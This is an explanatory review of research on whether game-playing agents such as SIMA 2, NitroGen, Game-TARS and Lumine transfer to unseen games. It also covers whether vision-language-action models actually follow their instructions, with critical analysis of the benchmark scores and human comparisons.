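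"Approaching" is generous for ASKA, where SIMA 2's 15% is less than half of the players' 32%. It is more reasonable for MineDojo, where the agent's 13% is about two-thirds of the players' 19%. But the human scores come from only 25 ASKA tasks and 16 MineDojo tasks, which the team considers representative, and *SIMA 2* doesn't report the agent's score on those same tasks. The MineDojo comparison is therefore between people's score on 16 tasks and the agent's score on 50.

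With samples this small, chance could have affected the scores a lot. The percentages match 8 successes in 25 and 3 in 16. If each task had one attempt, the Wilson interval would run from 17% to 52% for ASKA and from 7% to 43% for MineDojo. SIMA 2's score is just below the first interval and well inside the second. It was probably worse than first-time players in ASKA, but in MineDojo it could have been worse, equal or better.

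Longer time limits would probably have raised human scores more than the agent's, because people more often failed by running out of time, while the agent more often failed by exploring badly. Both failures score zero, even if the person was about to finish the task. The team reported human scores with and without the limits for the familiar games, but only one human score for each new game.

Scoring first attempts is the right choice for a zero-shot comparison, but it measures people when they know the game least. A person who fails the first task in ASKA will often do better on the fourth. SIMA 2's weights don't change between tasks and its memory is short, so without further training it will approach its fiftieth task much as it did its first. The claim covers the first few minutes of play and is weak evidence of who would be ahead after an hour.

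The team warns against reading too much into any direct comparison between the agents and people, mainly because they succeed and fail in such different ways. The scores do support the more modest conclusion that many of these tasks are hard for beginners of any kind, so a 15% success rate is not as poor as it looks when compared with a perfect score.

The human baseline differs between these results. SIMA 2 came close to people with plenty of experience in familiar games, but only within reach of people with no experience in new ones. A summary that says "near-human in both familiar and unfamiliar games" would hide a large drop.

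### The Gunk

ASKA and Minecraft are open worlds in which players gather, build and fight, much like the games SIMA 2 trained on. The team therefore also tried The Gunk, an adventure about a scavenger who cleans a planet with a handheld suction device. It is darker than the training games, follows a fixed plot and centres on a tool that none of them has.

SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of the game, as far as a checkpoint called "Campsite". It scanned objects, climbed ledges, jumped over gaps and cleared two areas of gunk. It inferred from the words "absorb" and "hold" on the screen that it should hold down the left mouse button to use the suction device.

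However, a member of the team instructed the agent throughout. The agent carried out each instruction, but the person decided where to go and in what order, which is a good part of the challenge in a story game. The opening of most story games is also a tutorial, which makes it easier. *SIMA 2* doesn't report how many instructions this took, how often the agent failed and tried again, or whether other runs went worse. The team chose to stop at the checkpoint and thinks the agent could have gone further.

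The demonstration in The Gunk has no success rate, so it can't be compared with the scores for ASKA or MineDojo. It shows that SIMA 2 can use an unfamiliar tool in an unfamiliar kind of game at least once, with guidance. The first tests of SIMA 2 in photorealistic worlds made by Genie 3, Google DeepMind's world-generating model, were also demonstrations and have the same limitation.

Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University, called SIMA 2 an interesting result, according to NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. He noted that earlier attempts to train one system on multiple games hadn't succeeded and that playing in real time from the screen alone is "hard mode". Many game-playing agents don't work under those restrictions, which is a fair reason to take a 15% success rate seriously.

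### SIMA since December 2025

As of early December 2026, Google DeepMind appears to have published no newer score for SIMA in a held-out game. SIMA 2 has improved in ASKA by practising there, but that is further training. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) still presents SIMA 2 as the current agent. It says the agent achieves "human-like play" and gives No Man's Sky, Valheim and Hydroneer as examples, all of which SIMA 2 trained on.

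They also announce a partnership with the makers of EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players share one economy and one continuous history. Research will begin in an offline copy of that game and then move to EVE Frontier, where the rules can change. EVE Frontier could be a demanding zero-shot test if the agent meets some of those rules without having trained on them. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* reports that Google DeepMind released Genie 4, the successor to Genie 3, in October 2026 and suggested that its worlds could train agents such as SIMA. The release included no new SIMA result.

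Other developers have trained agents on many more environments than SIMA 2's ten. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) describes an agent trained on 134 games that finished the main story of a Cyberpunk 2077 expansion it had never seen. The agent had trained on Cyberpunk 2077 itself, so the expansion is closer to a sequel than to a new game like ASKA.

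## New instructions, and whether the words direct the agent

A person can test an agent on something new, even in a familiar game, by giving it an instruction it hasn't trained on. How much its success proves depends on what is new about the instruction. The examples below use an invented agent whose training included the English instructions "chop down the tree", "open the red door" and "go to the blue house".

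| What is new | Example | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The wording | "Fell that tree" | Recognise a task it already knows |
| The combination | "Go to the red house" | Put familiar parts together |
| A concept | "Go to the greenhouse" | Understand a word that never came up in its gameplay training |
| The form | "Chop down the tree" in French, as emoji or as a sketch | Connect an unfamiliar kind of input with a task it knows |

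An instruction can be new in more than one way. SIMA 2's "ripe tomato" instruction rewords "go to the red house", but it also requires the agent to know that ripe tomatoes are red. A new form can make an instruction sound harder than it is, since an agent told in French to chop down a tree has the same task as one told in English.

### What SIMA 2 inherited from Gemini

The original SIMA was badly equipped for most of this because its language encoder, which converts instructions into numbers, was trained only on annotated gameplay. If no annotation contained the word "crimson", nothing in SIMA's training connected it with "red". SIMA's vision networks had been trained on outside data and might have picked out a crimson door, but the word would have been meaningless to the agent.

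Gemini, the model inside SIMA 2, had already learned from other text that ripe tomatoes are red and that *arbre* means "tree", so it only had to learn from gameplay how to reach a house or cut down a tree.

A model can lose this knowledge when it learns to act. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) tested robot-control models built on general-purpose models and found that they did not keep the original models' language ability when instructions became complex. Training one on paraphrased instructions helped, but its performance still fell severely. SIMA 2 kept most of Gemini's ability in maths, science and coding, but tests of those abilities don't measure how well it follows unusual instructions in a game.

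*SIMA 2* offers only individual demonstrations of unusual instructions, without success rates. These include the tomato-coloured house and the sketch of a tree. The agent also followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin after gameplay training in English only, and chopped down a tree when given an axe emoji and a tree emoji. Another instruction gave it a route to the second floor, left into a room with a tentacle, and along the hall to a virtual-reality headset. The team measured success rates on ordinary text instructions.

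The emoji and the tree sketch are weak evidence that instructions direct the agent, because an agent in a survival game may well chop down a nearby tree regardless of the instruction. The route is more convincing because few agents would reach that headset by accident. The tomato example would be stronger with a second run from the same spot, asking for a house of another colour.

Another demonstration comes closer to that kind of check. The team connected SIMA 2 to a larger model, Gemini Pro, which periodically received recent video and sent SIMA 2 written instructions. The user began with "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you". The combined agent then went left when told to go right, and equipped the item with the highest-numbered key when told to equip the one with the lowest. Its actions clearly depended on the words. But Gemini Pro could keep track of the rule and work out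 each opposite, so SIMA 2 itself may have received nothing harder than "go left". This, too, was one example with no success rate.

### Succeeding without following the instruction

Abi Raad and colleagues give the example of a scene with a knife, a cutting board and a carrot. An agent that has watched people cook will probably cut the carrot. If the instruction is "cut the carrot on the cutting board", the agent will get full marks without using the instruction.

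To find out how much of SIMA's success could have arisen this way, the team trained a version that received no instructions in training or in the tests. Google DeepMind describes its behaviour as "appropriate but aimless". For example, it might gather resources, as players often do, when the task was to walk somewhere.

On Google DeepMind's chart, the agent without language scored just above 30% of the specialist agents' level. The full SIMA agent scored about 165%, and agents tested in an environment they hadn't trained on scored about 90%. So most of SIMA's success depended on instructions, including in new environments, though the share it could have achieved without them varied between tests. On one set of No Man's Sky tasks, aimless but sensible behaviour was enough to score 11%, about a third of SIMA's 34%.

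The same kind of test can give very different results. In *LangForce* (2026), a robot-control model trained on images alone succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% with instructions. The researchers attribute the small gap to training and test scenes so alike that the image almost determined the action.

Training an agent without language shows whether a set of tasks requires instructions, but not whether an agent trained with instructions will follow one that conflicts with its habits. To find that out, a tester has to start the agent repeatedly from the same state and change only the instruction. In the kitchen, the tester might ask it to cut the carrot, then reset the scene and ask it to put the knife in the drawer.

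Suppose there are $m$ possible instructions from one starting state, and no attempt can complete more than one of the tasks. If the agent ignores the words, its probability $p_i$ of completing task $i$ is the same whichever instruction it receives. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so its average success rate is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i\le\frac{1}{m}.$$

An agent that ignores its instructions can't average more than 10% across ten of them, however skilled it is. With only one instruction, it could score as high as 100%, so the tester can't tell from the score whether the agent followed the instruction.

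Abi Raad and colleagues recommend testing several instructions from one starting state. Many of their tasks in the research simulators also included distractor objects, and the agent failed immediately if it touched one. In other tests, they interrupted the agent with a new goal to see whether it would switch.

### SIMA 2's stricter scoring

An agent can also complete a task without following the instruction. If the instruction is "open the inventory" and the agent flicks through every menu in the game, a program that checks the screen for the inventory would record a success as soon as the inventory appeared. SIMA 2's stricter tests guard against this by requiring the result to stay on the screen or the agent to stop once it has finished.

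The tests that chain instructions also make lucky successes much rarer. An agent with an 11% chance of completing each of three tasks by accident will complete all three only 0.13% of the time, if the chances are independent. An agent that succeeds at each task 80% of the time will complete all three 51% of the time.

The test with different instructions is still needed, because an agent that always cuts the carrot, puts down the knife and stands still would satisfy the rules about lasting results and stopping. *SIMA 2* reports no results for a version trained without language and no success rates for different instructions from the same state. Some of the low scores in new games may therefore not show that the agent understood the instructions. In Minecraft, for example, the original SIMA could plausibly have harvested dirt and fought a spider without understanding the request, since dirt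 is everywhere and spiders attack.

### Swapping and removing a robot's instructions

Researchers have run the missing tests on robots. The models tested, called vision-language-action models, take in images and an instruction and produce actions, as SIMA 2 does. Most of the tests use LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks for a simulated robot arm. Several models in the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) score 97% to 98.6% on the standard LIBERO test, but its tasks are the same as the training tasks, with only small changes in where the objects start.

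Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, replaced "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "xxx". The arm still made nearly the same movements and reached for the salad dressing. When they removed the bottle but kept the instruction, the arm grasped at the empty space. They also found that a model could separately put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but consistently failed when given a new instruction that combined the two tasks.

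*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the target to another object in the same scene, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. Success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to pick up the original object. Rewording the instructions lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 50 percentage points, so the paper's conclusion that models tend to ignore instructions completely is too strong. OpenVLA's successor, OpenVLA-OFT, lost only 16 points.

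*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes, and on the standard tasks with no instruction. All three had succeeded at more than 94% of the standard tasks with their usual instructions.

| Model | Standard tasks with no instruction | New instruction carried out | Usual task carried out anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
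| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Some of these failures could reflect a lack of skill, since the new tasks involved objects or movements that were rare or absent in training. But the last column shows that the models often did the old task competently, so lack of skill can't be the whole explanation. Removing the usual object from one set of scenes raised the average success rate on the new instructions from 20% to 40%. π0 did badly without instructions, so the words clearly affected it, yet it rarely carried out a new instruction.

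### Why the same model can obey in one scene and not another

The clearest experiment swaps instructions only between tasks that the model has learned, which holds skill constant. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, compared two parts of LIBERO. In LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share a single scene, so only the instruction indicates which one to do. In LIBERO-Object, each target object comes with its own set of surrounding objects, so the model can identify the task from the image alone. They kept the starting state fixed and gave the model the instruction for a different task that was possible in the scene.

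| Model and scenes | Swapped instruction carried out | Intended task completed when the instruction is unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Goal | 97% | 10–13% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Object | 0–1% | 97–100% |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Goal | 97% | 7–12% |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Object | 28% | 62–72% |

When the instructions in LIBERO-Goal were unreadable, both models defaulted to a single task, such as turning on the stove. Their success rates were therefore close to one in ten, the limit for agents that ignore the words. When the instruction was swapped in LIBERO-Object, π0.5 carried out the new task in 28% of attempts, the usual one in 30% and neither in 42%.

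A standard result from information theory helps to explain the contrast. If $O$ is the picture, $L$ the instruction and $A$ the action in the training data, then

$$I(A;L\mid O)\le H(L\mid O).$$

The left side measures how much the instruction adds to what the picture already shows about the correct action. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction is to someone who can see the picture. With ten equally common tasks in one scene, that uncertainty is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. If every scene has only one task, the uncertainty is zero, so the instruction adds nothing and a model can copy the demonstrations perfectly without learning to use it.

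This explains why a model may ignore instructions, but it doesn't always happen. π0.5 still used them to some extent in LIBERO-Object. Xie and Alanwar tried to create the problem by painting a coloured square on every LIBERO-Goal training image, with a different colour for each task. The square identified the task as reliably as the words did, but the model hardly learned to use it. It carried out 92% of swapped instructions, compared with 93% for a model trained without squares. They attribute this to the base model's existing ability to use language, which let it fit the data through the words before it needed the squares.

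### Obeying a sentence but not its paraphrase

A model can depend on an instruction while using little of its meaning. In LIBERO-Goal, it could link each of the ten training sentences to one fixed routine. Such a model would pass the swap test with the original sentences but might fail if they were reworded.

LIBERO-Para tests this with paraphrases of the LIBERO-Goal instructions. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that seven models' scores fell by 22 to 52 percentage points on the paraphrases. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports scores from 51% to 82% for newer models. *CoBoVLA* (2026) reports 81.1% for a small model that separates language understanding from control, about 10 points below its standard score.

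The size of the drop depends heavily on the paraphrases. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* found that OpenVLA-OFT lost about 33 points on LIBERO-Para but only 10.4 on another set that kept every object's name. Renaming the objects seems to cause much of the drop. Even when objects are renamed, a model may partly understand the instruction. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026) describes a policy that chose the right object when the instruction used a synonym but then failed to finish the task.

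Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked inside two models to see which changes to an instruction affected their actions. Reversing a direction, such as replacing "left" with "right", had a strong effect, as did leaving the instruction empty. Using more general words or naming absent objects had relatively little effect. The result for absent objects is worrying, because a model should act differently when an instruction is impossible to carry out. The experiment measured whether words influence the action, so even a strong effect doesn't show that the model acted correctly.

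### Making the words count for more

SIMA already uses one remedy, classifier-free guidance. At each step, the software calculates the agent's preferences among possible actions with and without the instruction, then exaggerates the difference:

$$\pi_{\text{CFG}}=\pi(\text{image},\text{words})+\lambda\big[\pi(\text{image},\text{words})-\pi(\text{image})\big].$$

Without an instruction, an agent in front of a tree and a house might give the tree a score of 3 and the house a score of 1. An instruction to go to the house might change these to 2.5 and 2, so the tree still scores higher. With $\lambda=1$, the adjustment adds each change a second time. The tree then scores $2.5+(2.5-3)=2$ and the house $2+(2-1)=3$, so the agent goes to the house. In three research simulators, SIMA did noticeably worse without this adjustment, though still much better than the agent trained without language.

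Fang and colleagues applied a similar adjustment to robot movements. It raised π0.5's success rate on their new instructions from 13.2% to 16.8%, or to 21.7% when a separately trained vision-only model supplied the comparison. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate rose only from 0.4% to at most 2.1%. The method amplifies the effect the words already have, so it can't do much for a model that has learned to ignore them.

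Changing the training data addresses the cause more directly. *CAST* (2025) adds alternative instructions and actions for the same view, so that the view no longer determines the instruction. If a recording shows a robot turning right towards a hallway, the software might add an example in which the robot is told to go to a door and turns left.

### What this means for giving tasks by prompt

The robot tests show that a new prompt can fail to produce a new behaviour, contrary to what users usually assume, even when the agent has mastered both the requested task and the one it usually does in that scene. The failure is easy to miss because the agent may complete the usual task smoothly. An agent can also score well on ordinary instructions and still fail this way, so before relying on prompts, a user needs to know how often it follows them when the surroundings suggest a different task.

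There are good reasons to expect SIMA and SIMA 2 to follow instructions better than the worst robot models. Players standing in the same part of an open world may build, fight, explore or open a menu, so the picture seldom determines the instruction. In some of the recordings, one person gave live instructions to another, so the words caused the actions. The large gap between SIMA and its version without language fits this account. So does the result in LIBERO-Goal, where the model also had to rely on words to choose among many tasks and followed instructions 97% of the time. But none of this measures how SIMA 2 would respond in a game like ASKA if told to walk past the trees and leave them alone.

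Evidence from Minecraft suggests that precise instructions can be a problem in games too. *Steering Visuomotor Policy in Open Worlds via Cross-View Goal Alignment* (Cai, Mu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks such as hunting the sheep in the right-hand fence, where killing a sheep in the left-hand one counts as failure. STEVE-1, an agent that takes written instructions, succeeded less than 20% of the time on most of the tasks. An earlier agent that received a frequently updated outline of the target reached more than 80%. The paper's new agent, ROCKET-2, matched or beat that agent's best results on most tasks with far fewer updates. In these tests, a separate model read the written instruction and marked the target, so the agent controlling the character did not have to interpret language.

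## Unseen games after wider training: NitroGen, Game-TARS, Lumine and D2E

SIMA 2 trained on ten environments and succeeded in roughly one in seven attempts at tasks in new games. If breadth of training produces transfer, agents trained on hundreds of games might do better. NitroGen trained on more than 1,000 games and Game-TARS on about 500. Lumine, by contrast, trained on only one, and D2E used recordings of games to prepare a model for controlling robots.

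### NitroGen's 52% gain came after fine-tuning

Behaviour cloning needs to know which buttons the player pressed, and most videos of games don't show this. For *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) collected 71,000 hours of videos in which players display a picture of their gamepad in a corner of the screen, with the pressed buttons lit up. An image network read the buttons and joysticks from this picture, and it got 96% of button states right when checked against recordings of the actual inputs. The team then masked the gamepad so that the agent couldn't copy from it, and removed stretches in which the player did little, which left 40,000 hours.

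The agent sees a single frame and produces the next 16 steps of gamepad input, while the game pauses for the network to compute them. It can't take instructions, so it has to infer the task from the frame alone. Its training data is broad but uneven. Fifteen games supplied more than 1,000 hours each, together over a third of the total, and action role-playing games make up 35% of the hours.

The headline claim is a relative improvement of "up to 52%" in unseen games. To test this, the team left one game out of pretraining and then fine-tuned the agent on recordings of that game. They compared it with an identical network that trained from scratch on the same recordings with the same computing budget. They did this for a 3D action role-playing game and for a roguelike, a kind of game with randomly generated levels. The scores in *NitroGen* are average rates of task completion:

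| Held-out game | Recordings used | From scratch | Pretrained, then fine-tuned | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action game, combat | 30 hours | 48.3% | 73.3% | 25.0 | 52% |
| Action game, navigation | 30 hours | 48.0% | 60.0% | 12.0 | 25% |
| Action game, game-specific tasks | 30 hours | 63.3% | 66.6% | 3.3 | 5% |
| Roguelike, all tasks | 60 hours | 48.1% | 53.0% | 4.9 | 10% |
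| Roguelike, all tasks | 120 hours | 57.8% | 65.6% | 7.8 | 13% |
| Roguelike, all tasks | 240 hours | 76.0% | 81.0% | 5.0 | 7% |

The 52% gain is the best of these six results and amounts to 25 percentage points. As with SIMA, common skills transferred much better than skills specific to one game. In the roguelike, doubling the recordings of the game itself from 120 to 240 hours raised the score of the network trained from scratch by 18 points, more than the 8 points that pretraining added at 120 hours. The scores may be imprecise. In its main tests, the team made five attempts at each of three tasks per game, and if the held-out tests were similar, the combat score could depend on a handful of attempts.

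Magne and colleagues report no zero-shot score for NitroGen on a held-out game. Without fine-tuning, it completed between 38% and 62% of tasks, depending on the type of task and game, but these were games the team had not held out of training. Some of them generate their levels at random, so at least those layouts were new. Magne and colleagues wrote in an early version of the abstract that NitroGen "transfers effectively to unseen games", and added "when fine-tuned" in the version published at a conference in June 2026.

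### Game-TARS against beginners in web games

*Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed research group, describes a general-purpose vision and language model that can play new games without fine-tuning. The team trained it on more than 20,000 hours of play, along with ordinary text and images and records of software agents writing code and using websites. Some players described their thoughts aloud while playing, and the team transcribed what they said to teach the agent when to reason. The agent's three basic actions are moving the mouse by some distance, clicking, and pressing keys.

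Part of the training prepared the agent for unfamiliar controls. In some recordings, the researchers swapped keys and stated the new controls in the prompt. If X replaced W for "move forward", for example, the agent had to read the prompt to know which key to press. They also multiplied mouse movements by random amounts, because the same movement turns the view further in some games than in others. The agent had to work out the scale from what happened on the screen.

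The unseen environments were four browser games, four maps in ViZDoom (a research version of the shooter Doom) and the navigation simulator MiniWorld. The team didn't update the weights for any of them. The prompt for the browser games gave the basic rules and controls. The training included racing and shooting games, so some of the genres were not new.

Game-TARS beat new human players in two of the browser games, one about jumping and one about flying, and came fairly close to them in most of the others. It outscored GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on nearly every ViZDoom map. Those three models are more than a year old, so the result doesn't show how Game-TARS would compare with current ones.

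The human comparison is weaker than it sounds. The team compared the best score among at least four people with the agent's best score from at least five runs. In two of the games, the score covered only 20 seconds of play, and the games paused while the agent computed its moves.

Taking the best run also favours players whose scores vary more. If scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best of five is about $\mu+1.16\sigma$ and the best of four about $\mu+1.03\sigma$. Suppose an agent averages 100 points with a standard deviation of 40, while people average 130 with a standard deviation of 10. The agent's best of five would be about 147 and the best of four people about 140. The agent would appear to be ahead, although people score 30 points more on average.

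### Lumine trained on one game and played three others

*Lumine* (2025), also from ByteDance Seed, describes an agent trained on only one game, *Genshin Impact*, an open-world role-playing game. The team started with a general-purpose model with seven billion weights and trained it on 1,731 hours of human play, then on 200 hours paired with instructions and 15 hours paired with written reasoning. Lumine processes the screen five times a second, controls the keyboard and mouse, and plays in real time.

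The team then put it into three unfamiliar games with the same weights and the same prompt, which was to complete the main story:

| New game | How it differs from *Genshin Impact* | Lumine | New human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wuthering Waves* | Similar controls, combat and open world | First two missions in 107 minutes | 101 minutes |
| *Honkai: Star Rail* | Turn-based battles, separate zones, no jumping | First chapter in 7 hours | 4.7 hours |
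| *Black Myth: Wukong* | Realistic graphics, much harder combat | Basic movement and fighting, but no longer tasks completed | No time given |

This is strong zero-shot evidence, because the agent kept going for hours in whole games it had never played. *Wuthering Waves* came out after the cutoff date for the original model's training data, so contamination is unlikely. Lumine also played without anyone telling it what to do next, whereas a member of the SIMA 2 team gave that agent such instructions in *The Gunk*. However, the games themselves gave Lumine a lot of guidance, since they mark the next destination on the screen and show hints about which key to press.

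Lumine's mistakes suggest that it was largely reusing habits from *Genshin Impact*. In *Wuthering Waves* it called the monsters and characters by *Genshin* names. In *Honkai: Star Rail* it kept trying to jump across gaps, which that game doesn't allow. It got through battles partly because the game shares some keys with *Genshin*, but it never learned that certain skills require choosing a target. After several defeats by the final boss, it lowered the difficulty and narrowly won. *Black Myth: Wukong* hides the health bar during exploration, and Lumine mistook the missing bar for a sign of a cutscene and waited for it to end.

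Lumine also struggled because its memory holds only the last 20 frames, or four seconds, and its most recent written thought. When a wall blocked the direct route to a destination, it would start on a detour, then turn back once the reason for the detour had dropped out of memory.

The human average times come from five people, some of whom may have skipped the dialogue while others read all of it, and the team offers them only as a reference. A completion time can also include any number of failed attempts. An agent that loses a battle four times and wins on the fifth has completed it, so a time of 107 minutes doesn't imply a high success rate on first attempts.

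### D2E's 63% is about labelling recordings

In *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) report that their inverse dynamics model reached 63% keyboard accuracy in Battlefield 6, a shooter it had not trained on. The model infers from a recording what the player pressed, so the score measures the accuracy of those inferences, not skill at playing the game. Its purpose is to label ordinary YouTube videos so that other models can learn from them.

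If $o_t$ is the picture at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action, a player has to choose using

$$P(a_t\mid o_1,\dots,o_t,\;a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}),$$

whereas the labelling model estimates

$$P(a_t\mid o_1,\dots,o_{t+\tau},\;a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}).$$

The extra $\tau$ steps give the model information about what happened next. If the view suddenly rises, the player probably pressed the jump key. A player has to decide whether to jump before any of this happens, so a model that labels actions perfectly might still be unable to predict when jumping would help.

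Even accuracy at predicting a player's next action without seeing the future is a poor measure of skill. The Game-TARS team compared two versions of their agent. One predicted 59% of the actions in recorded play correctly and the other 47%, but the less accurate version succeeded more often in live combat tasks, at 22% against 15%. More than 90% of recorded actions repeat the previous one, so a model can score well by always predicting a repeat. The version that played better had trained with less weight on these repeats, and it was correct on 39% of the steps where the action changed, compared with 12% for the other.

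The 63% figure also appears to be a mistake. In the results table in *D2E*, the general labeller scores 47.8% on Battlefield 6 without further training, 52.6% with a sample of labelled play in its context, and 58.6% after fine-tuning. A specialist trained on the game scores 62.4%. The closest number to 63% is 63.17, which measures how well the model tracked vertical mouse movement. The zero-shot labeller was therefore about 15 points behind the specialist, although Choi and colleagues say in the text that the two were level. In an unseen 2D game it beat the specialist by 27.8% to 11.7%, though both were usually wrong.

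The sample of play was more useful for the mouse. Without it, the sizes of the predicted movements were off by a factor of more than three, but in-context adaptation to the sample brought them within about 7% of the correct values.

Choi and colleagues also tested whether pretraining on game recordings could help with robot tasks. They pretrained a one-billion-weight model on the recordings, then trained it in simulation on the LIBERO tabletop tasks and the CANVAS navigation tasks.

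| Pretraining on games | LIBERO, all tasks | LIBERO, long tasks | CANVAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 54.2% | 75.3% |
| 259 hours with recorded actions | 96.6% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| The same, plus about 1,055 hours labelled by the model | 92.2% | 87.2% | 83.3% |

The improvement on long LIBERO tasks is large, and it is surprising that keyboard and mouse recordings help a robot arm so much. However, this is transfer with fine-tuning, and the standard LIBERO tests are very close to the training tasks. The gain on CANVAS is less certain because it is 12 more successes in 150 attempts. The 95% intervals are 68% to 82% without the labelled videos and 77% to 88% with them.

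### Newer agents and what they held out

Several teams published comparable agents later in 2026, often replacing human recordings with practice in purpose-built games. In *Player-1*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to copy 6,044 recordings of play, then used reinforcement learning in 16 simple games they had built to teach skills such as aiming, driving and dodging. The reinforcement learning raised the smaller model's success rate on 300 Minecraft tasks from 10.5% to 38.3%, although none of the 16 games was Minecraft. The skills transferred, but Minecraft wasn't a fully held-out environment because the recordings included a public collection of Minecraft play.

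*From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) uses software to write the training games. Scripted players demonstrate each game for the agent to copy. The software rejects tasks that an agent could complete without using the instruction, the kind that made some robot models ignore their prompts.

A smaller experiment is closer to a true zero-shot test. *Conflict-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation in Aligned Action Spaces for Cross-Game Generalization* (2026) trains one network to imitate several teachers, each from a different browser game, and then tests it in games it hasn't practised. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that the network completed an opening task in 26 of 30 runs in one new game and 24 of 30 in another. The best rival methods succeeded in 19 and 12 runs. Every method scored zero on a second task in each game, which the time limit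 made impossible.

*GameWAM* (2026) tests an even smaller change of game, from Minecraft to VoxeLibre, which is similar but has different graphics and menus. The researchers converted the controls without changing the agent's weights and tested only six simple tasks, such as chopping a log. They concluded that part of the agent's skill carried over, but said they were not claiming broad transfer.

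### Whether more training games help

To find out whether training on more games helps, researchers have to vary the number of games within one experiment and keep everything else the same. None of the four main agents was tested this way.

Game-TARS comes nearest to isolating the effect of wider training. Adding training data from other games raised its success rate in Minecraft from 42% to 65%, and adding other kinds of data raised it to 72%. But Minecraft was one of the training games, so this gain, like SIMA's 67% advantage over specialists, doesn't show transfer to an unseen game. The extra data also made the training longer, not just more varied. NitroGen's experiment compares pretraining on about 1,000 games with no pretraining, so it can't show whether 1,000 games are better than 100. In D2E, the additional videos improved navigation but hurt performance with the robot arm, possibly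 because the videos' labels were less accurate than recorded actions and accuracy may matter more for precise movements.

Lumine shows that an agent doesn't need many training games to do well in a similar one. It doesn't show that one game is enough in general, because its performance fell as the new games became less like *Genshin Impact*. (Too much else changed in its successor, Lumine 2, for a comparison between the two to isolate the effect of the extra training games.)

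Ouyang and colleagues report that practising in a wider range of synthetic games improved transfer. The most thorough evidence comes from a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, which *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* summarises. They trained models in 120 configurations, varying the amount of data, world diversity and model size. More data mainly improved performance in the training worlds. Training in more diverse worlds improved transfer to related worlds but gave only limited gains in distant ones.

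They also found that the models first learned how to use the controls, which helped in nearly every world, and later learned about particular worlds, which helped only in those worlds and similar ones. NitroGen's results fit this account, since pretraining added 25 points in combat but only 3 on game-specific tasks. Adding games therefore seems worthwhile mainly when some of them resemble the game the agent will face.

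### Why the scores can't be ranked

It is tempting to line up NitroGen's 73%, Lumine's 107 minutes and SIMA 2's 15% in ASKA and ask which agent transfers best. The numbers measure different things under different conditions:

| System | Training on the new game before the test | What the score measures | Whether the game waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| NitroGen | 30 to 240 hours of recordings | Average task completion | Yes |
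| Game-TARS, browser games | None | Best of at least five runs | Yes |
| Lumine | None | Time to finish a story, with retries | No |
| D2E's labeller | None for the 47.8% | Share of key presses identified | It doesn't play |

The ranking of two models can reverse depending on whether the game pauses while they decide what to do. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* describes a comparison on four sets of games between GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, and a much smaller model trained on gameplay. GPT-5.6 Sol led 52.1 to 33.9 when the games paused for each decision, but trailed 17.6 to 29.5 when they kept running.

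Giving every agent the same test removes some of these differences, but the test may still suit some agents better than others. Ouyang and colleagues ran NitroGen on their 300 Minecraft tasks, and it failed all 2,400 attempts. NitroGen cannot read the written instructions that came with the tasks, and even a skilled player without those instructions would have had to guess what to do.

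## General-purpose models in games without gameplay training

A general-purpose model that could play a new game using only what it already knows would have little need for training on hundreds of others. GPT-5.6 Sol led when the games paused while it chose an action, but lost that lead when they ran in real time. The need for gameplay training may therefore depend on whether the model has to act in real time.

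### Gemini before and after gameplay training

*SIMA 2* contains the most direct comparison. The team tested ordinary Gemini models, playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse, on tasks from SIMA 2's ten training environments that software could check. They worked hard on the prompts so that the models would at least write their actions in the right format. Gemini Flash-Lite, SIMA 2's base model, succeeded in 3.2% of attempts, and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%. After gameplay training, SIMA 2 came close to experienced human players in the same environments.

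The team concludes that pretraining on text and images doesn't produce competent control, which has to be trained separately. The evidence supports this well for these models, which date from 2025. But SIMA 2 had practised in all ten environments, so the gap doesn't measure transfer between games.

### What the training cost

Gemini's losses in coding, mathematics and science didn't all come from the same stage of training. Each figure below is a change relative to the original model's score:

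| Test | After copying recorded play | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

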